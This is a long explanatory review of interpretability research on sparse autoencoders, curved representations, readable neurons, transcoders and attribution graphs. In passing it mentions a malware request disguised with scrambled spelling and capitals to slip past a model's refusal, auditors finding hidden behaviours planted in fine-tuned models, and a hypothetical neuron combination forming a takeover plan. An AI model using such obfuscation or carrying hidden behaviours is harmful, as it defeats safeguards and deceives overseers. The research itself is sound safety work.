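*Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana et al., 2025) argues that every type of SAE has built-in assumptions about the geometry of concepts. A latent's receptive field is the region of activation space where it is active. The latent can represent exactly one concept only if this region has the same shape as the set of activations that contain the concept. The encoder's design limits which regions are possible, and therefore which concepts a latent can isolate.

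In a ReLU autoencoder, latent i is active wherever wᵢ·x + cᵢ is positive, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary. Suppose a model stored "cold", "mild" and "hot" at 1, 2 and 3 along one direction. A flat boundary could separate "cold" or "hot" from the other two values, but not "mild", which lies between them. If the three values lay on an arc, a flat boundary could separate any one of them from the others. So a curve can make individual values easier for later layers to separate, even though it makes the concept harder to describe with one direction.

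In a TopK autoencoder, a latent must also be among the *k* largest to be active, so the region where it is active depends on the other latents' directions as well as its own. This lets it separate some concepts that a flat boundary can't. But *k* is the same for every input, whether the concepts present need one dimension each or several.

| Design | Where a latent can be active | Can isolate concepts without a flat boundary between them | Can give concepts different numbers of dimensions |
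|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU and JumpReLU | One side of a flat boundary | No | Yes |
| TopK | Regions that differ in angle | Partly | No |

Hindupur and colleagues conclude that different SAEs are not interchangeable, and that a researcher who switches designs may find some concepts and lose others. They built a new SAE, SpaDE, to handle both properties in the table, and report that it found concepts the others had missed.

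That design has its own drawbacks, however. When Bhalla and colleagues trained SpaDE on Llama 3.1 8B, it explained only about 62% of the variance. They classify it as a point-based method, one that rebuilds an activation as a weighted average of landmarks. They prove that landmarks can't separate two manifolds that a model has added together, because each landmark stands for a particular combination. Such a method would need 84 landmarks to cover every pair of weekday and month, whereas a dictionary of directions could use 7 + 12 = 19 directions. To choose the right design, a researcher would have to know a good deal about the geometry that the SAE was supposed to reveal.

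### Steering along a curve

Adding a fixed direction is also a crude way to change a concept that varies around a circle. If the seven days of the week are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, the straight line from Monday to Thursday passes within about 0.22 of the centre, where it is far from every day. The arc between them passes through Tuesday and Wednesday.

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, compared the two routes in Llama 3.1 8B. They asked questions whose answers were weekdays, months, letters or ages, averaged the activations for each answer, and drew a smooth curve through the averages. They fitted a second curve to the model's output probabilities. Then they moved the activations from one answer to another in 50 steps, either along the curve or in a straight line. At each step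 they measured how far the output probabilities p were from the nearest point q on the curve of normal outputs:

distance = −log Σᵢ √(pᵢqᵢ)

They also checked how well the distance between two answers in activation space predicted the distance between them along the output curve:

| Concept | Correlation with output distances: curve, straight line | Departure from normal outputs: curve, straight line |
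|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99, 0.89 | 0.34, 0.93 |
| Months | 0.89, 0.53 | 0.36, 1.09 |
| Letters | 0.999, 0.71 | 2.42, 6.95 |
| Ages | 0.999, 0.36 | 5.21, 13.49 |

On average, steering along the curve kept the outputs about 2.8 times closer to normal ones than steering along the straight path. The most likely answer moved through the days in order on the curve, but on the straight path it jumped between days that aren't neighbours, and unrelated words sometimes became more likely than any single day.

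Part of this result follows from the method. The curve from Monday to Thursday passes through the average activations for Tuesday and Wednesday, so the model should give those answers there. In a second experiment that avoids this problem, Wurgaft and colleagues chose a path along the output curve and searched for activations that would produce it, without giving the search the activation curve. The paths they found lay closer to the activation curve than a straight line did. For weekdays, the fit (R²) was 0.77, compared with 0.42 for the straight line. For ages, it was only 0.47, compared with 0.24. The researchers also limited the search to dimensions they had already selected to fit the curve.

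They obtained similar results for a 5 × 5 grid that the model had learned from its prompt, where steering could change the row without changing the column. In a small video model of a car in a valley, steering along the curve moved the car smoothly uphill, while steering along a straight line blurred it. In all these cases the researchers knew the concept's values and their order beforehand, but nobody knows what curve to draw for a concept such as sarcasm.

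### Seven days or a continuous ring?

Researchers observe only the activations for the seven days and draw the curve by connecting them. The arc between Monday and Tuesday might represent something, such as Monday evening, or the model might never use it. Engels and colleagues found signs that the arc does represent times between days. In Mistral 7B, "very late on Monday" moved the activation slightly towards Tuesday, and "very early on Monday" moved it towards Sunday.

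Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim tested this in *Spokes, not a Ring* (October 2026) and found seven separate states. They moved the activation around the ring at a constant speed in layer 2 of Llama 3.1 8B and measured the effect near the end of the network. The output hardly changed close to each day and changed quickly between days. Wurgaft and colleagues had found smooth changes, but they steered at layer 28 of 32, where few layers remain to amplify some differences and suppress others. Steering at layer 2 on the same prompts produced stepwise changes.

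The gaps between days on the ring did not encode the time of day either. When Gupta and colleagues varied the hour in "It was {time} on {day}", 99.8% of the variation between hours lay outside the plane of the ring. Within the plane, changing the hour moved the activation by at most 6.3 degrees, compared with 44 to 60 degrees between neighbouring days, and phrases about the weather moved it about as much as the hour did. When the model completed "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the predicted time by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large move outside the plane made it 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later.

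Neither uncertainty about the day nor ordinary web text filled the gaps between days. For sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", the activations stayed near the line from the centre to one of the two days and moved inwards as the sentence became less certain. For web text, Gupta and colleagues took 49,678 excerpts ending in a weekday, and the activations for each day were widely scattered at first. When they swapped the final word for each of the other six days and subtracted the average of the seven versions, the activations fell into seven clusters, because the preceding text had mostly shifted all the days together.

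This is good evidence against reading the weekday ring as a continuous scale of time. It is weaker evidence about manifolds in general, because weekdays are discrete and Gupta and colleagues leave colour and other continuous concepts for later work. They also caution that nobody fully understands why some regions of activation space are less sensitive than others.

The result changes what counts as a failure of an SAE. If the model has seven states, an SAE with one latent for each day loses no information about which day it is. The order of the days would still be present in the angles between the seven directions, though not in their labels. Dividing a continuous concept, such as temperature, into seven pieces would be arbitrary.

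### What linear methods can still do

A circle lies in a plane, which is a linear subspace. Engels and colleagues therefore accept that their circles are linear in this sense and deny only that they are one-dimensional. They note that any multi-dimensional feature can be written as a sum of one-dimensional ones, so an activation that contains circles is still a sum of directions. Linear probes can read cos θ and sin θ separately, and distributed alignment search can swap the whole plane if the researcher allows it at least two dimensions. Feucht and colleagues used linear methods throughout their study of months.

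Csordás, Potts and colleagues (2024) present a stricter challenge in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*. They trained small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and keep a running summary, to memorize and repeat a list of tokens. The smallest networks, with 48 or 64 hidden units, distinguished the positions in the list by magnitude rather than direction. Csordás and colleagues call these onion representations because the items form layers of different sizes and any direction cuts through several layers at once.

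Decimal notation similarly stores several digits in one number. If we store 3, 1 and 4 as 3 + 0.1 + 0.04 = 3.14, all three digits are encoded along one line. To read the second digit, we have to remove the first and ignore the third, and no single multiplication does that. A linear probe or a swap of subspaces would miss the second digit.

Networks with 128 or more hidden units learned to store each position in its own linear subspace, so the onion may be a solution for networks with too few units to do this. The onion disproves the claim that networks always store concepts linearly, but it is not evidence that large transformers use such codes.

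### Would a complete list of features explain a model?

The strong feature hypothesis goes further than the claim that every representation is linear. It holds that a network's whole computation consists of operations on linear features, and that people can understand each feature by itself. If so, a large enough catalogue of features would completely describe the model. The many directions that researchers have found do not establish the hypothesis, and there are several reasons to doubt it.

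Some variables may have no meaning outside the network's computation. For example, a program that repeats a step ten times needs a counter, and a network might store something similar along a single direction. A researcher who looked for a common theme in the texts that activate that direction would find none, because understanding the counter requires knowing the procedure that uses it.

A dictionary of latents can also grow without adding understanding. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes separately. A small dictionary might have six latents, one for each colour and one for each shape, while a larger one could have nine, one for each coloured shape. The larger dictionary would be more detailed, but it would hide that the model represents colour and shape independently.

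Finally, some of a network's knowledge may not be represented anywhere in it. A chess program needs a record of where the pieces are, but it may have no feature for the rule for how a knight moves. The rule could exist only in how the program responds to many different positions. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this kind of knowledge tacit. Nobody has measured how much of a language model's knowledge is tacit, but if much of it is, researchers will not find it by describing activations better, whether as directions or curves. They will have to study how the network turns one activation into the next.

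## Can individual neurons be read after all?

A transformer does part of its computation in MLP neurons. Each neuron computes one number from the activation that enters its layer, then adds a fixed vector, scaled by that number, to the residual stream. If researchers could read these neurons, they would need no labels or learned dictionary, because the network already supplies the units. Most researchers gave up on reading individual neurons in the early 2020s. Nick Cammarata argued in an October 2026 essay for Goodfire, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, that they had misread the evidence.

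### Why researchers gave up on neurons

Around 2020, Chris Olah, Cammarata and others tried to reverse-engineer InceptionV1 neuron by neuron. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) describes polysemantic neurons as the main obstacle. The most famous responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. AISafety.info's *what are polysemantic neurons* gives the usual interpretation, that cats and cars shared no underlying feature and the neuron had acquired two unrelated ones. Superposition offered a reason a network would do this.

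Neurons in language models looked less interpretable. In 2023, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-4 describe the 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, then tested how well the descriptions predicted each neuron's activity. Cammarata writes that about 1.7% of the neurons, or roughly 5,200, were interpretable by the team's most generous measure. The same year, Bricken and colleagues had a person rate the neurons of their one-layer model for interpretability from 0 to 14. The median neuron got 0, meaning that the rater could not form any hypothesis about it.

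### A neuron for V shapes

Cammarata looked again at the images that activate the cat-car neuron and asked for the first time what single thing they might have in common. He saw that they all contained a V shape, which appears in a cat's pointed face and in the front of a car seen at an angle.

Any two things have something in common, so a label that fits both cats and cars is not very informative by itself. This one also fits other images that activate the neuron. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* mentions the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, and says that round shapes inhibit the neuron. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that the neuron responds to foxes' faces but not to a Dobermann's. The label "cats and cars" would not have predicted these responses.

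However, the neuron still detects cats and cars, rather than only the V shape they share. Head Topics reports that Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to make this clear. The new reading changes the explanation for why the two are grouped. If a network groups things because they look alike, the first meaning a researcher finds for a neuron is a clue to the rest. It would reveal almost nothing about them if the network had grouped them only because they rarely occur together.

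Cammarata also withdraws the circuit that he and Olah used to introduce superposition. In that circuit, a car feature appeared to spread into several dog neurons, from which later neurons could recover it. He says that no later neuron reads that combination and that, as far as he knows, nobody has published a second circuit of the same kind.

His best evidence comes from retraining InceptionV1. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret. He added architectural changes that engineers had since developed to help deep layers learn, but kept the model size and training data the same. He now judges 99–100% of the neurons in that layer to be easily interpretable. He fixed the problem without adding neurons, so a shortage of them can't be the main reason the original was hard to read. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. In the smaller ones,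 neurons covered broader concepts, such as many kinds of car, rather than several unrelated concepts. But "easily interpretable" is his own judgment, and an image classifier has a much narrower job than a language model.

### Neurons that branch

Cammarata explains most apparent polysemanticity in language models by what he calls recursive generalization. A neuron starts with one meaning and grows offshoots, which can grow offshoots of their own. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last would call the neuron polysemantic.

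Thezvi's review of the essay quotes another case, in which a neuron in a frontier model responded mostly to "pr", but also to some Bengali and to web addresses in Base64, an encoding that turns text into letters and digits. Cammarata thought he had finally found an arbitrary mixture, but when he decoded the addresses and translated the Bengali, he found "pr" words there too.

Enough intermediate steps can connect almost any two inputs, though, so a plausible chain is weak evidence that a neuron acquired its meanings that way. The order in which the meanings appeared during training is much better evidence. Cammarata says he has watched neurons develop this way and has found the same pattern everywhere he has looked. For most published models, nobody outside the company that trained them can check this, because the intermediate versions from training are not available.

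### Compressing a sparse layer

Even if neurons can branch, superposition may still mix their meanings. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) tested whether squeezing a layer into fewer neurons would produce polysemantic ones. They trained a five-layer language model on simple children's stories. Each MLP had 8,192 neurons, and a TopK rule left only eight active for each token.

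These sparse neurons were easy to read. Given a description of a neuron, a language model could distinguish texts that activated it from texts that did not with 86.6% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers then trained a new MLP to copy one layer. It had only 1,024 neurons, but any number of them could be active, and it copied the layer closely, with a normalized error of 0.078.

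For each sparse neuron, 80% of the associated activity in the copy fell on about 20 dense neurons. In the other direction, each dense neuron drew 80% of its activity from about 150 sparse ones. One dense neuron combined four that had nothing obvious in common:

- one active on "own", which promoted words for parts of the body
- one active on "they", which promoted verbs
- one active on "together", which promoted "again" and "in"
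- one active on "upon", which promoted expressions of time

The figure of 150 adds little to the figure of 20. If 8,192 neurons each spread over 20 of 1,024 others, each of the 1,024 must receive from 160 on average. The unrelated meanings matter more. They show that compression can produce the kind of neuron that superposition predicts in a network that processes real sentences, rather than features the researchers made up.

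Whether this happens in ordinary training is another matter. The dense layer's only task was to copy a layer with eight times as many neurons, and a language model never receives such a target. Korznikov and colleagues also trained dense models directly on the same stories, which makes a better comparison:

| MLP | Neurons per layer | Accuracy of descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | 256 | 56.5% |
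| Dense | 1,024 | 60.5% |
| Dense | 8,192 | 66.7% |
| Sparse, eight active | 8,192 | 86.6% |

The large dense model was only slightly easier to read than the small ones, which suggests that having too few neurons isn't the only reason they are hard to read. Most of the improvement in readability came from limiting how many neurons could be active at once. A defender of superposition could answer that even 8,192 neurons are too few for these stories. In the compressed layer, sparse neurons that were often active together tended to share the same dense neurons, so the packing wasn't arbitrary.

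### What the percentages measure

In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job (often with small related offshoots), about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood.

A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation. Qwen's neurons multiply two readings of the incoming activation h:

a = SiLU(g·h) × (u·h)

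Here g and u are lists of weights, and SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e^(−z)), which is close to z when z is large and close to zero when z is very negative. The first factor works like a gate. When it is open, the sign of a depends on u·h, so a neuron can be strongly positive on some texts, where it adds its output vector, and strongly negative on others, where it subtracts it. A neuron with large positive values on legal documents and large negative values on recipes would have two meanings, one at its positive pole and one at its negative pole.

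The rise from 1.7% to 90% is therefore not a like-for-like comparison, as thezvi also points out. The two studies differ in at least four ways:

| | OpenAI, 2023 | Cammarata's audit, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-2 XL | Qwen3-32B |
| Unit | Neuron | Pole |
| Tools | GPT-4 | Newer AI models and agents |
| Question | Does a description predict the neuron's activity well enough? | Do the activations have one main job? |

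A neuron can easily pass the second test and fail the first. In one of Cammarata's examples, a neuron responds strongly to the Titanic and weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. The description "the Titanic" correctly identifies its main function, but anyone who used it to predict the neuron's activity would be wrong about steam engines.

Cammarata also went back to GPT-2 XL, and Hindustan Times reports that he now finds one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons. Since the model is the same, most of the rise must come from better tools or an easier question, but the figures do not show how much comes from each. With 500 neurons, sampling error is only about four percentage points either way, so the main uncertainty is what counts as one meaning.

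Cammarata accepts this in a footnote, where he writes that the share depends on how many weak activations one includes and what one counts as a single thing. He says he kept a number mainly because early readers felt lost without one. He thinks the number matters less than why several things share a neuron.

### One meaning or several?

Nanda called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*. He thought the essay was too loose about what counts as a single meaning, and several of its examples still looked polysemantic to him.

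How many meanings a neuron has depends heavily on who is counting. *NeuronScope* (2026) describes a system of AI agents that breaks a neuron's activating texts into small conditions and groups the similar ones. In one layer of Llama 3.1 8B, a version of this system found about five groups per neuron. For instance, a neuron might have one group for causes and another for a use of prepositions. Cammarata might well count these as one job with offshoots. A neuron may also have a single meaning that the researcher doesn't recognize. A commenter on *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* imagines someone who knows little thermodynamics looking at a direction that tracks entropy. To that person, its examples would seem unrelated.

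On 10 November 2026, Goodfire published a technical companion to the essay, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). To try to make the question less subjective, the researchers grouped a neuron's activations by which earlier components caused them and how later components used them, and called each group a mode. In Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, most neurons had either a single mode or one that accounted for nearly all of the neuron's causal effect. The researchers concede that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

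They also tested whether descriptions predict anything, which the 90% figure does not measure:

- A language model given a neuron's description could tell with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would be active in a passage.
- When they switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activations with ones simulated from the description, they recovered 73% of the damage that such a replacement could repair.
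- Their agents wrote texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens.

The first result is less impressive than it sounds because the comparison was with random text. Even a description as vague as "something about ships" would rule out most random passages. The simulation is a harder test because it must predict how strongly the neuron activates at each token, but Tigges and colleagues ran it only where the neuron was strongly active.

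Another reply is to look at what a neuron adds to the residual stream instead of what activates it. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that is active on a prompt about a password cracker and on one about the author of a Gospel. These inputs are unrelated, but in both cases the neuron makes the word "John" more likely, for John the Ripper and for the evangelist. An automated description of the neuron's activations did not mention "John". In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once.

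This is a good answer to the claim that neurons mix unrelated things arbitrarily. It is less helpful for using the neuron as a detector, because a reader still can't tell from a high value whether the text is about passwords or the Bible.

### Neurons in combination

According to Hindustan Times, Nanda also worries that reading single neurons cannot guarantee a complete picture. A neuron for pointed objects might be harmless by itself but form part of a plan to take over the world when active together with a neuron for socks.

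The small XOR network from the discussion of interventions shows a milder version of the problem. One of its neurons detects whether at least one input is 1, and the other detects whether both are. Even with these exact descriptions, a researcher can't tell that the network detects whether exactly one input is 1 without also knowing how the output combines the two neurons.

This would be manageable if only a few neurons mattered at a time. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) had already reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAEs. Tigges and colleagues then measured sparsity in their Qwen model, a mixture of experts, where each layer has many small MLPs (the experts) and a router sends each token to a few of them. When they kept only the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts and set the other 92.2% to zero,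 the model's loss rose by just 2.9%.

The critique *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models. Larger models needed more neurons but a smaller share of their total. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number needed for each token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. If researchers failed to understand 3% of those 286,000, about 8,600 neurons would be missing from their account of a single token.

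The critique also found that Goodfire's measurement left out an expert that is always active. Including it raises the share of active neurons the Qwen model keeps from 7.8% to about 18%, or to 12% if all the neurons are ranked together. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the router, which had already sorted the tokens. inneratom-ai had not yet checked whether this was also true of Goodfire's model, and planned a separate labelling study to test the 90% claim.

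Cammarata responds to the problem of scale by arguing that explaining some neurons makes others easier to explain. As in a crossword, each explained neuron limits what its neighbours could be doing, so a whole network may be easier to understand than one part of it. He expects something like "deception" to have many components that researchers could find only by mapping the surrounding network. He says the idea that this may be most of what interpretability needs is highly speculative.

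### Steering with a few neurons

If neurons are good units, researchers should be able to control a model with them. The vector that a neuron adds to the residual stream can serve as the steering direction.

Shone and Dunlap tried this in a second post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. They chose neurons by the texts that activated them, by automated descriptions and by the words their output vectors promoted. These vectors steered open models about as well as trained methods did, without labelled examples or extra training. As detectors of harmful text, the neurons usually beat keyword search but did less well than classifiers trained on labelled data. Shone and Dunlap also report that neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models. SAEs have had a similar record on detection, and neurons are available without training, so these results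 weaken the practical case for training a dictionary first.

Changing very few neurons is sometimes enough to flip a model's decision. The discussion of *Do we need sparsity afterall?* describes doing this with about five neurons in the late layers. Behaviours spread over more neurons needed larger sets, which were harder to work with. The post itself adds that the neurons often had roles such as selecting an answer or suppressing generic words, rather than a clear meaning. Neurons in late layers act almost directly on the choice of the next word, so it isn't surprising that a few of them can change it, and this effect is little evidence of how the model arrived at the decision.

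Even if every MLP neuron were readable, much of a transformer, including the residual stream and attention, would still need other methods. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that networks probably do use superposition, but in the residual stream. In Llama 3.1 8B, for example, 458,752 MLP neurons write to a stream of only 4,096 dimensions, so the stream needs compression far more than the neurons do. She also argues that superposition in both places would cause too much interference. Dan Balsam, Goodfire's chief technology officer, takes a similar view in The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*. He considers MLPs fairly tractable already, but expects researchers to need one kind of tool for the residual stream and another, which breaks down the weights, for attention.

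## Does analysing weights and circuits explain more than analysing activations?

Researchers who want to break down a network's weights argue that activations alone can't show how it computes. Activations depend on both the weights and the input, so some of their structure comes from the data. For instance, if every red object in the data is a square, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) could represent "red square" with one latent instead of two, even if the network handles colour and shape separately. Similarly, many latents were easy to interpret in SAEs trained on transformers with random weights, even though those networks had learned nothing.

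A network's weights are the same for every input and determine what it does with each one, including inputs nobody has tried. Goodfire points out that reading a model's activations doesn't immediately explain the computations behind them. But weights are hard to interpret without data, because a strong connection between two units that are never active together has no effect on what the network does. The main methods analyse both weights and activations.

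### Replacing the MLPs

An SAE makes a copy of an activation. A transcoder instead takes the activation that enters an MLP and predicts the MLP's output, using a few active latents out of many. It therefore replaces a step of the computation rather than describing its result. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used a cross-layer transcoder, in which a latent reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

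a_ℓ = JumpReLU(E_ℓ h_ℓ)

ŷ_ℓ = D_1→ℓ a₁ + D_2→ℓ a₂ + … + D_ℓ→ℓ a_ℓ

Here h_ℓ is the residual stream at layer ℓ, E_ℓ contains the encoder weights, and a_ℓ lists the strengths of that layer's latents. D_k→ℓ contains the directions that the latents of layer k add at layer ℓ, and ŷ_ℓ is the predicted MLP output. Training reduces the sum of the squared error over all layers and a sparsity penalty.

The largest transcoder for an 18-layer research model had 10 million latents, of which 88 were active on an average token. The largest for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, had 30 million, with 235 active. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced every MLP in the 18-layer model, its most likely next token stayed the same on half of the test prompts. They excluded prompts on which the model was wrong or more than 80% confident, so easy words did not inflate the figure.

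To explain the model's answer to a particular prompt, they correct the replacement for that prompt. At each layer and position, they add the difference between the MLP's real output and the transcoder's prediction as a fixed error term. They also freeze the attention patterns and layer normalisation scaling factors at their values from the original run. The corrected replacement then gives exactly the same output as the model.

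Adding an error term guarantees that the replacement matches the model's output on the original input, however poor the transcoder is. Suppose an MLP squares its input and the transcoder multiplies it by four. For an input of 3, the MLP gives 9 and the transcoder gives 12, so an error term of −3 corrects the output to 9. If we raise the input to 4 and keep the same error term, the MLP gives 16 but the corrected transcoder gives 13. To find out whether the replacement works like the model, researchers have to make the same change to both and compare the effects.

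Freezing the attention patterns and scaling factors makes the direct effects between latents linear. The effect of latent s on a later latent t is

A = a_s × w

where a_s is the strength of s on this prompt and w is the total weight of the direct routes from s to t. Adding up all the effects on t gives its input before the threshold. An attribution graph displays these effects as arrows between the prompt's tokens, the active latents, the error terms and the possible next tokens. A short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so the researchers keep only the nodes and arrows with the most influence on the output. This typically cuts the number of nodes tenfold and the behaviour explained by about 20%.

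### From Dallas to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. In one example, the model completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might first work out that Dallas is in Texas, or it might have memorized the whole answer.

The researchers grouped latents with related meanings by hand. In the resulting graph, latents for Dallas activate latents for Texas, while latents for the word "capital" activate others that promote naming a capital. Both routes lead to latents that promote "Austin". The researchers concluded that the model takes both steps, although a shortcut also contributes to the answer.

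They tested this by pushing each group of latents to a negative multiple of its normal strength:

- Suppressing the Dallas group weakened the Texas group but hardly affected the group for naming a capital. The model then named other state capitals.
- Suppressing the "capital" group weakened the group for naming a capital and left Texas largely unchanged.
- Suppressing the group for naming a capital made the model continue with something other than a capital.

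They then ran the prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas to find the latents for California. When they suppressed the Texas latents in the original prompt and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento".

A probe could have shown at most that the activations contain "Texas". The graph also shows what activated the Texas latents and what depends on them, and the swap confirms that the answer changes accordingly. But the other tests are partly circular. With the attention patterns frozen, suppressing one latent is almost certain to have the predicted direct effect on the next, because the same fixed weights produce both the prediction and the result. Ameisen and colleagues therefore regard the indirect effects further along the chain as the real test, and Lindsey and colleagues give most weight to changes in the model's answer.

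Tracing connections can also correct a label based on activations alone. For the sum 36 + 59, the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku has separate routes for the last digit and for the approximate size of the answer. One latent on the last-digit route responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. The researchers had first labelled it as representing sums ending in 5, based on the texts that activated it. But a latent computed directly from the two numbers can't detect such sums in general. Its input is one amount for the first number plus another for the second, so its inputs for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 add up to the same total as its inputs for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. If it is active on the first two sums, it must also be active on at least one of the other two, which don't make 5. The network therefore needs an intermediate step that recognizes particular pairs of digits, such as 6 and 9.

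Suppressing the latents for numbers ending in 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, as though the model had added 9 and 9 to get the last digit. But suppressing the latents for numbers ending in 9 gave 91, while the same reasoning predicts 92. The two-route account is roughly right but doesn't predict every result.

### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even in those cases they found only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. They selected the published examples from these successes.

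One limit is that error terms have arrows going out but none coming in, so a researcher cannot trace a route back past them. In an example graph for the 18-layer model, 61% of the influence on the output led back to the prompt's tokens, and the rest came from error terms. With a separate transcoder for each layer, only 37% led back to the tokens. Error terms can also hide the most important part of the computation. When a user disguised a request for malware with scrambled spelling and capital letters, Claude 3.5 Haiku refused, but almost every node on the scrambled words was an error term, so the researchers could not trace what had caused the refusal.

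Freezing attention also hides why a head attends to one token rather than another. In the earlier example with Aunt Sally, the graph shows only that "Sally" appeared earlier and made "Sally" more likely. It doesn't show why the second "Aunt" makes a head attend to "Sally", which is the interesting question. Similarly, when the model correctly chose option B as the year the Second World War ended, the graph traced the answer to a latent that is active after "(B)", but did not show how the model determined that 1945 was right. Ameisen and colleagues write that in many such cases their graphs are essentially useless.

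Attribution graphs also leave out inactive latents, though their inactivity can be part of the explanation. Claude 3.5 Haiku has latents that promote saying it can't answer, and latents for familiar names suppress them. The model answers a question about Michael Jordan partly because these "can't answer" latents are inactive, so a graph of the active latents omits them. Researchers found them by comparing the prompt with one about an invented "Michael Batkin", for which they are active, but this method requires knowing which prompts to compare.

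Researchers can measure whether the rest of a graph is faithful. On 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues switched off each latent in turn and found a rank correlation of 0.72 between its influence in the graph and its actual effect on later latents. They also made the same changes in both the corrected replacement and the 18-layer model itself, and the resulting shifts in activations had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 one layer later. The discrepancies grew considerably over further layers, especially in the size of the shifts, and larger dictionaries did slightly worse. The graphs are therefore more reliable for short chains of causes than for long ones.

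Cross-layer transcoders may make the chains look shorter than they are. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph built with a separate transcoder for each layer showed a chain of seven latents for Copenhagen, while the cross-layer graph reduced them to latents in the first layer. The cross-layer graph is much easier to read, but the per-layer graph also showed Copenhagen and Denmark latents reinforcing each other through the layers. If the model does this, the cross-layer graph misrepresents how it reaches "Denmark".

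### A test on a known mechanism

A stricter test is whether a method can recover a mechanism that researchers have already worked out by other means. In 2023, Michael Hanna and colleagues studied how GPT-2 Small completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". They found MLP neurons that together promote years later than the starting year and suppress earlier ones. In *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, Goodfire trained a cross-layer transcoder with 589,824 latents on the same model to see whether it would find this mechanism.

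It partly did. The most influential latents promoted larger numbers and were active on text just before a large number. But the details differed from the earlier account:

- One of the highest-ranked latents promoted years above 60 almost regardless of the starting year, so it would promote 62 even after 90.
- Another had an effect only for starting years between 6 and 14, and a third only for 11.
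- One did the reverse of the task by promoting small numbers, although it ranked 14th of 137 in influence.
- Another promoted even numbers after odd ones. It was also active before the second half of pairs such as "pros and cons".

The latents with narrow ranges look like entries in a lookup table, whereas Hanna and colleagues found neurons that respond across the whole range of years. The sparsity penalty could explain this difference, since it favours many narrow latents over a few general ones, just as it favours dividing a circle into arcs. However, Goodfire chose its latents using a single prompt and suggests that combining several might give a cleaner result. The test is good evidence that transcoders find relevant parts of a mechanism with much less work, but weaker evidence that they divide the mechanism up as the model does.

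Training the cross-layer transcoder takes the most compute. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that it takes about 210 hours on one H100, a data-centre chip, for Gemma 2 2B and about 3,844 hours for Gemma 2 9B. Researchers can then use the trained transcoder on any number of prompts, and Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced software for making graphs of open models. The manual work is harder to reduce. Ameisen and colleagues could find no single latent that was active on all 12 prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during", so they had to group similar latents, and they did this by hand because no automatic method worked well enough.

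### Connections that hold for every prompt

An attribution graph describes a model's computation on one prompt, but the weights between transcoder latents are the same for every prompt, so they might reveal the general mechanism. If latent s feeds latent t through the residual stream, the connection V is the dot product of the vector that s adds to the stream and the direction that t reads from it.

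Most of these connections are hard to interpret, because millions of latents share one stream and nearly all of them overlap a little. For example, one latent promotes the names of games, but many of its strongest connections led to unrelated latents. When Ameisen and colleagues examined the connections of 1,000 latents on about 150 million tokens, they found that even among the largest positive weights, a significant proportion joined latents that were never active together.

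They therefore weighted each connection by how active the two latents are at the same time:

V × (average of a_s a_t) / (average of a_t)

This removed many unrelated connections and made the rest easier to interpret. But the ranking then depended heavily on the data, and some extremely small weights ranked as important. The formula also misses suppression. If s always keeps t inactive, the two are never active together, so the average of a_s a_t is zero and the connection disappears from the list. Analysing a transcoder's weights therefore still depends partly on the data, which researchers had hoped to avoid.

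### Splitting the weights into parts

Transcoders also discard the network's weights, which is a drawback for anyone who wants to understand them. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, argue that explaining a network with functions other than its own makes it hard to edit the network precisely or to predict how it will behave on a different kind of data. They instead use parameter decomposition, which writes the network's weights as a sum of simple parts, only a few of which the network needs for any one input.

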